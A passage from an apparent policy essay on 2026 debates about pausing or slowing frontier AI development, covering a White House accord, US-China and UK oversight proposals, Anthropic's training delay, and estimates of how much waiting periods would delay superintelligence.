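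This view started another argument in late November. Its supporters call it SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander, who had favored short, carefully timed pauses, wrote against it, and Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin wrote critical replies. All of them take the danger from AI seriously, but after the events of 2026 they still disagreed about what a company should do when its rivals keep going.

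### What governments did

On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards. Amodei says it also encourages measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

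The accord could help people notice a danger sign, since auditors and boards may find problems that a company's managers would miss or ignore. But it lets development continue by default, and an audit stops development only if someone has the power and the will to act on it.

The United States and China also began to prepare for AI incidents. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting them. The hotline could give both governments some of the information a joint trigger would require, but each would have to trust the other to report its own companies' failures.

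Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Nearly everyone in the debate could accept that principle, because it doesn't specify how much control people must lose before AI development has to stop.

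Britain made a similar proposal on November 30. The Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham wanted nations to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. It also said that a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction could be near. Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. If AI research accelerates as quickly as Burnham fears, the tipping point could come before the negotiations end.

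### How much time the new measures would buy

Anthropic announced its own measures on the same day as Burnham. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company was delaying its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. No security incident had caused the delay. It was therefore a precaution, not a response to a danger sign or a crossed threshold.

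Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland instead measured the pause by how much it would delay dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay of only two or three days, because research continues while the training run is paused. Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. If both are right, a company can give up a large part of its lead and delay dangerous capabilities very little.

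Waiting before using a new model for AI research seems to have a larger effect. Anthropic will wait 14 days, and Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects that if the 14-day wait continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The longer wait would delay the automation of research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

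Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two, but even the wait he wants from the whole industry would provide only about a third of a year. Because the two analyses share a model, their similar results don't independently confirm each other.

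### The search for a trigger in December

By early December, people who wanted to slow AI had several mechanisms to choose from.

| Proposal | What starts it | What developers must do | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period (Amodei) | Any new model with significantly greater capabilities | Not use the model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days pass, unless an agency extends the wait |
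| Blocking at capability thresholds (Amodei) | A model reaches a threshold without matching improvements in safety and security | Not train or deploy the model | The improvements are in place |
| Limit on computing power for AI research (Lifland) | The limit itself, without a finding of danger | Do less research on more capable AI | A decision to raise the limit |
| Immediate pause in AI research (Lifland) | Nothing further | Stop while the United States negotiates with China | A deal on a slower pace, or a judgment that China will race regardless |

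Only the second of these is a conditional pause in the full sense. The waiting period depends on how capable a model is and applies even if every test is reassuring, so it works more like a speed limit. It could become a conditional pause if the agency had to extend the wait whenever a specified danger sign appeared.

Amodei would also let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that presents an "unacceptable risk to the public". He wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power, because companies can't be trusted to weigh the public's interests against their own. But Lifland expects people to dispute the decisions whatever the process, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle them. This is one reason to prefer a limit on computing power, which an agency can enforce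 without first showing that a particular model is dangerous.

Both want AI development to slow down, but they disagree here about the quality of the tests. In the numerical example, a 30% chance of an unclear result made the party at 40% prefer an immediate pause to a conditional rule. Lifland's doubts about risk assessment are another reason to prefer an immediate pause. But the party at 5% would have little reason to accept a strict limit on research, because it would lose some of the benefits of AI before anyone had found a danger sign.
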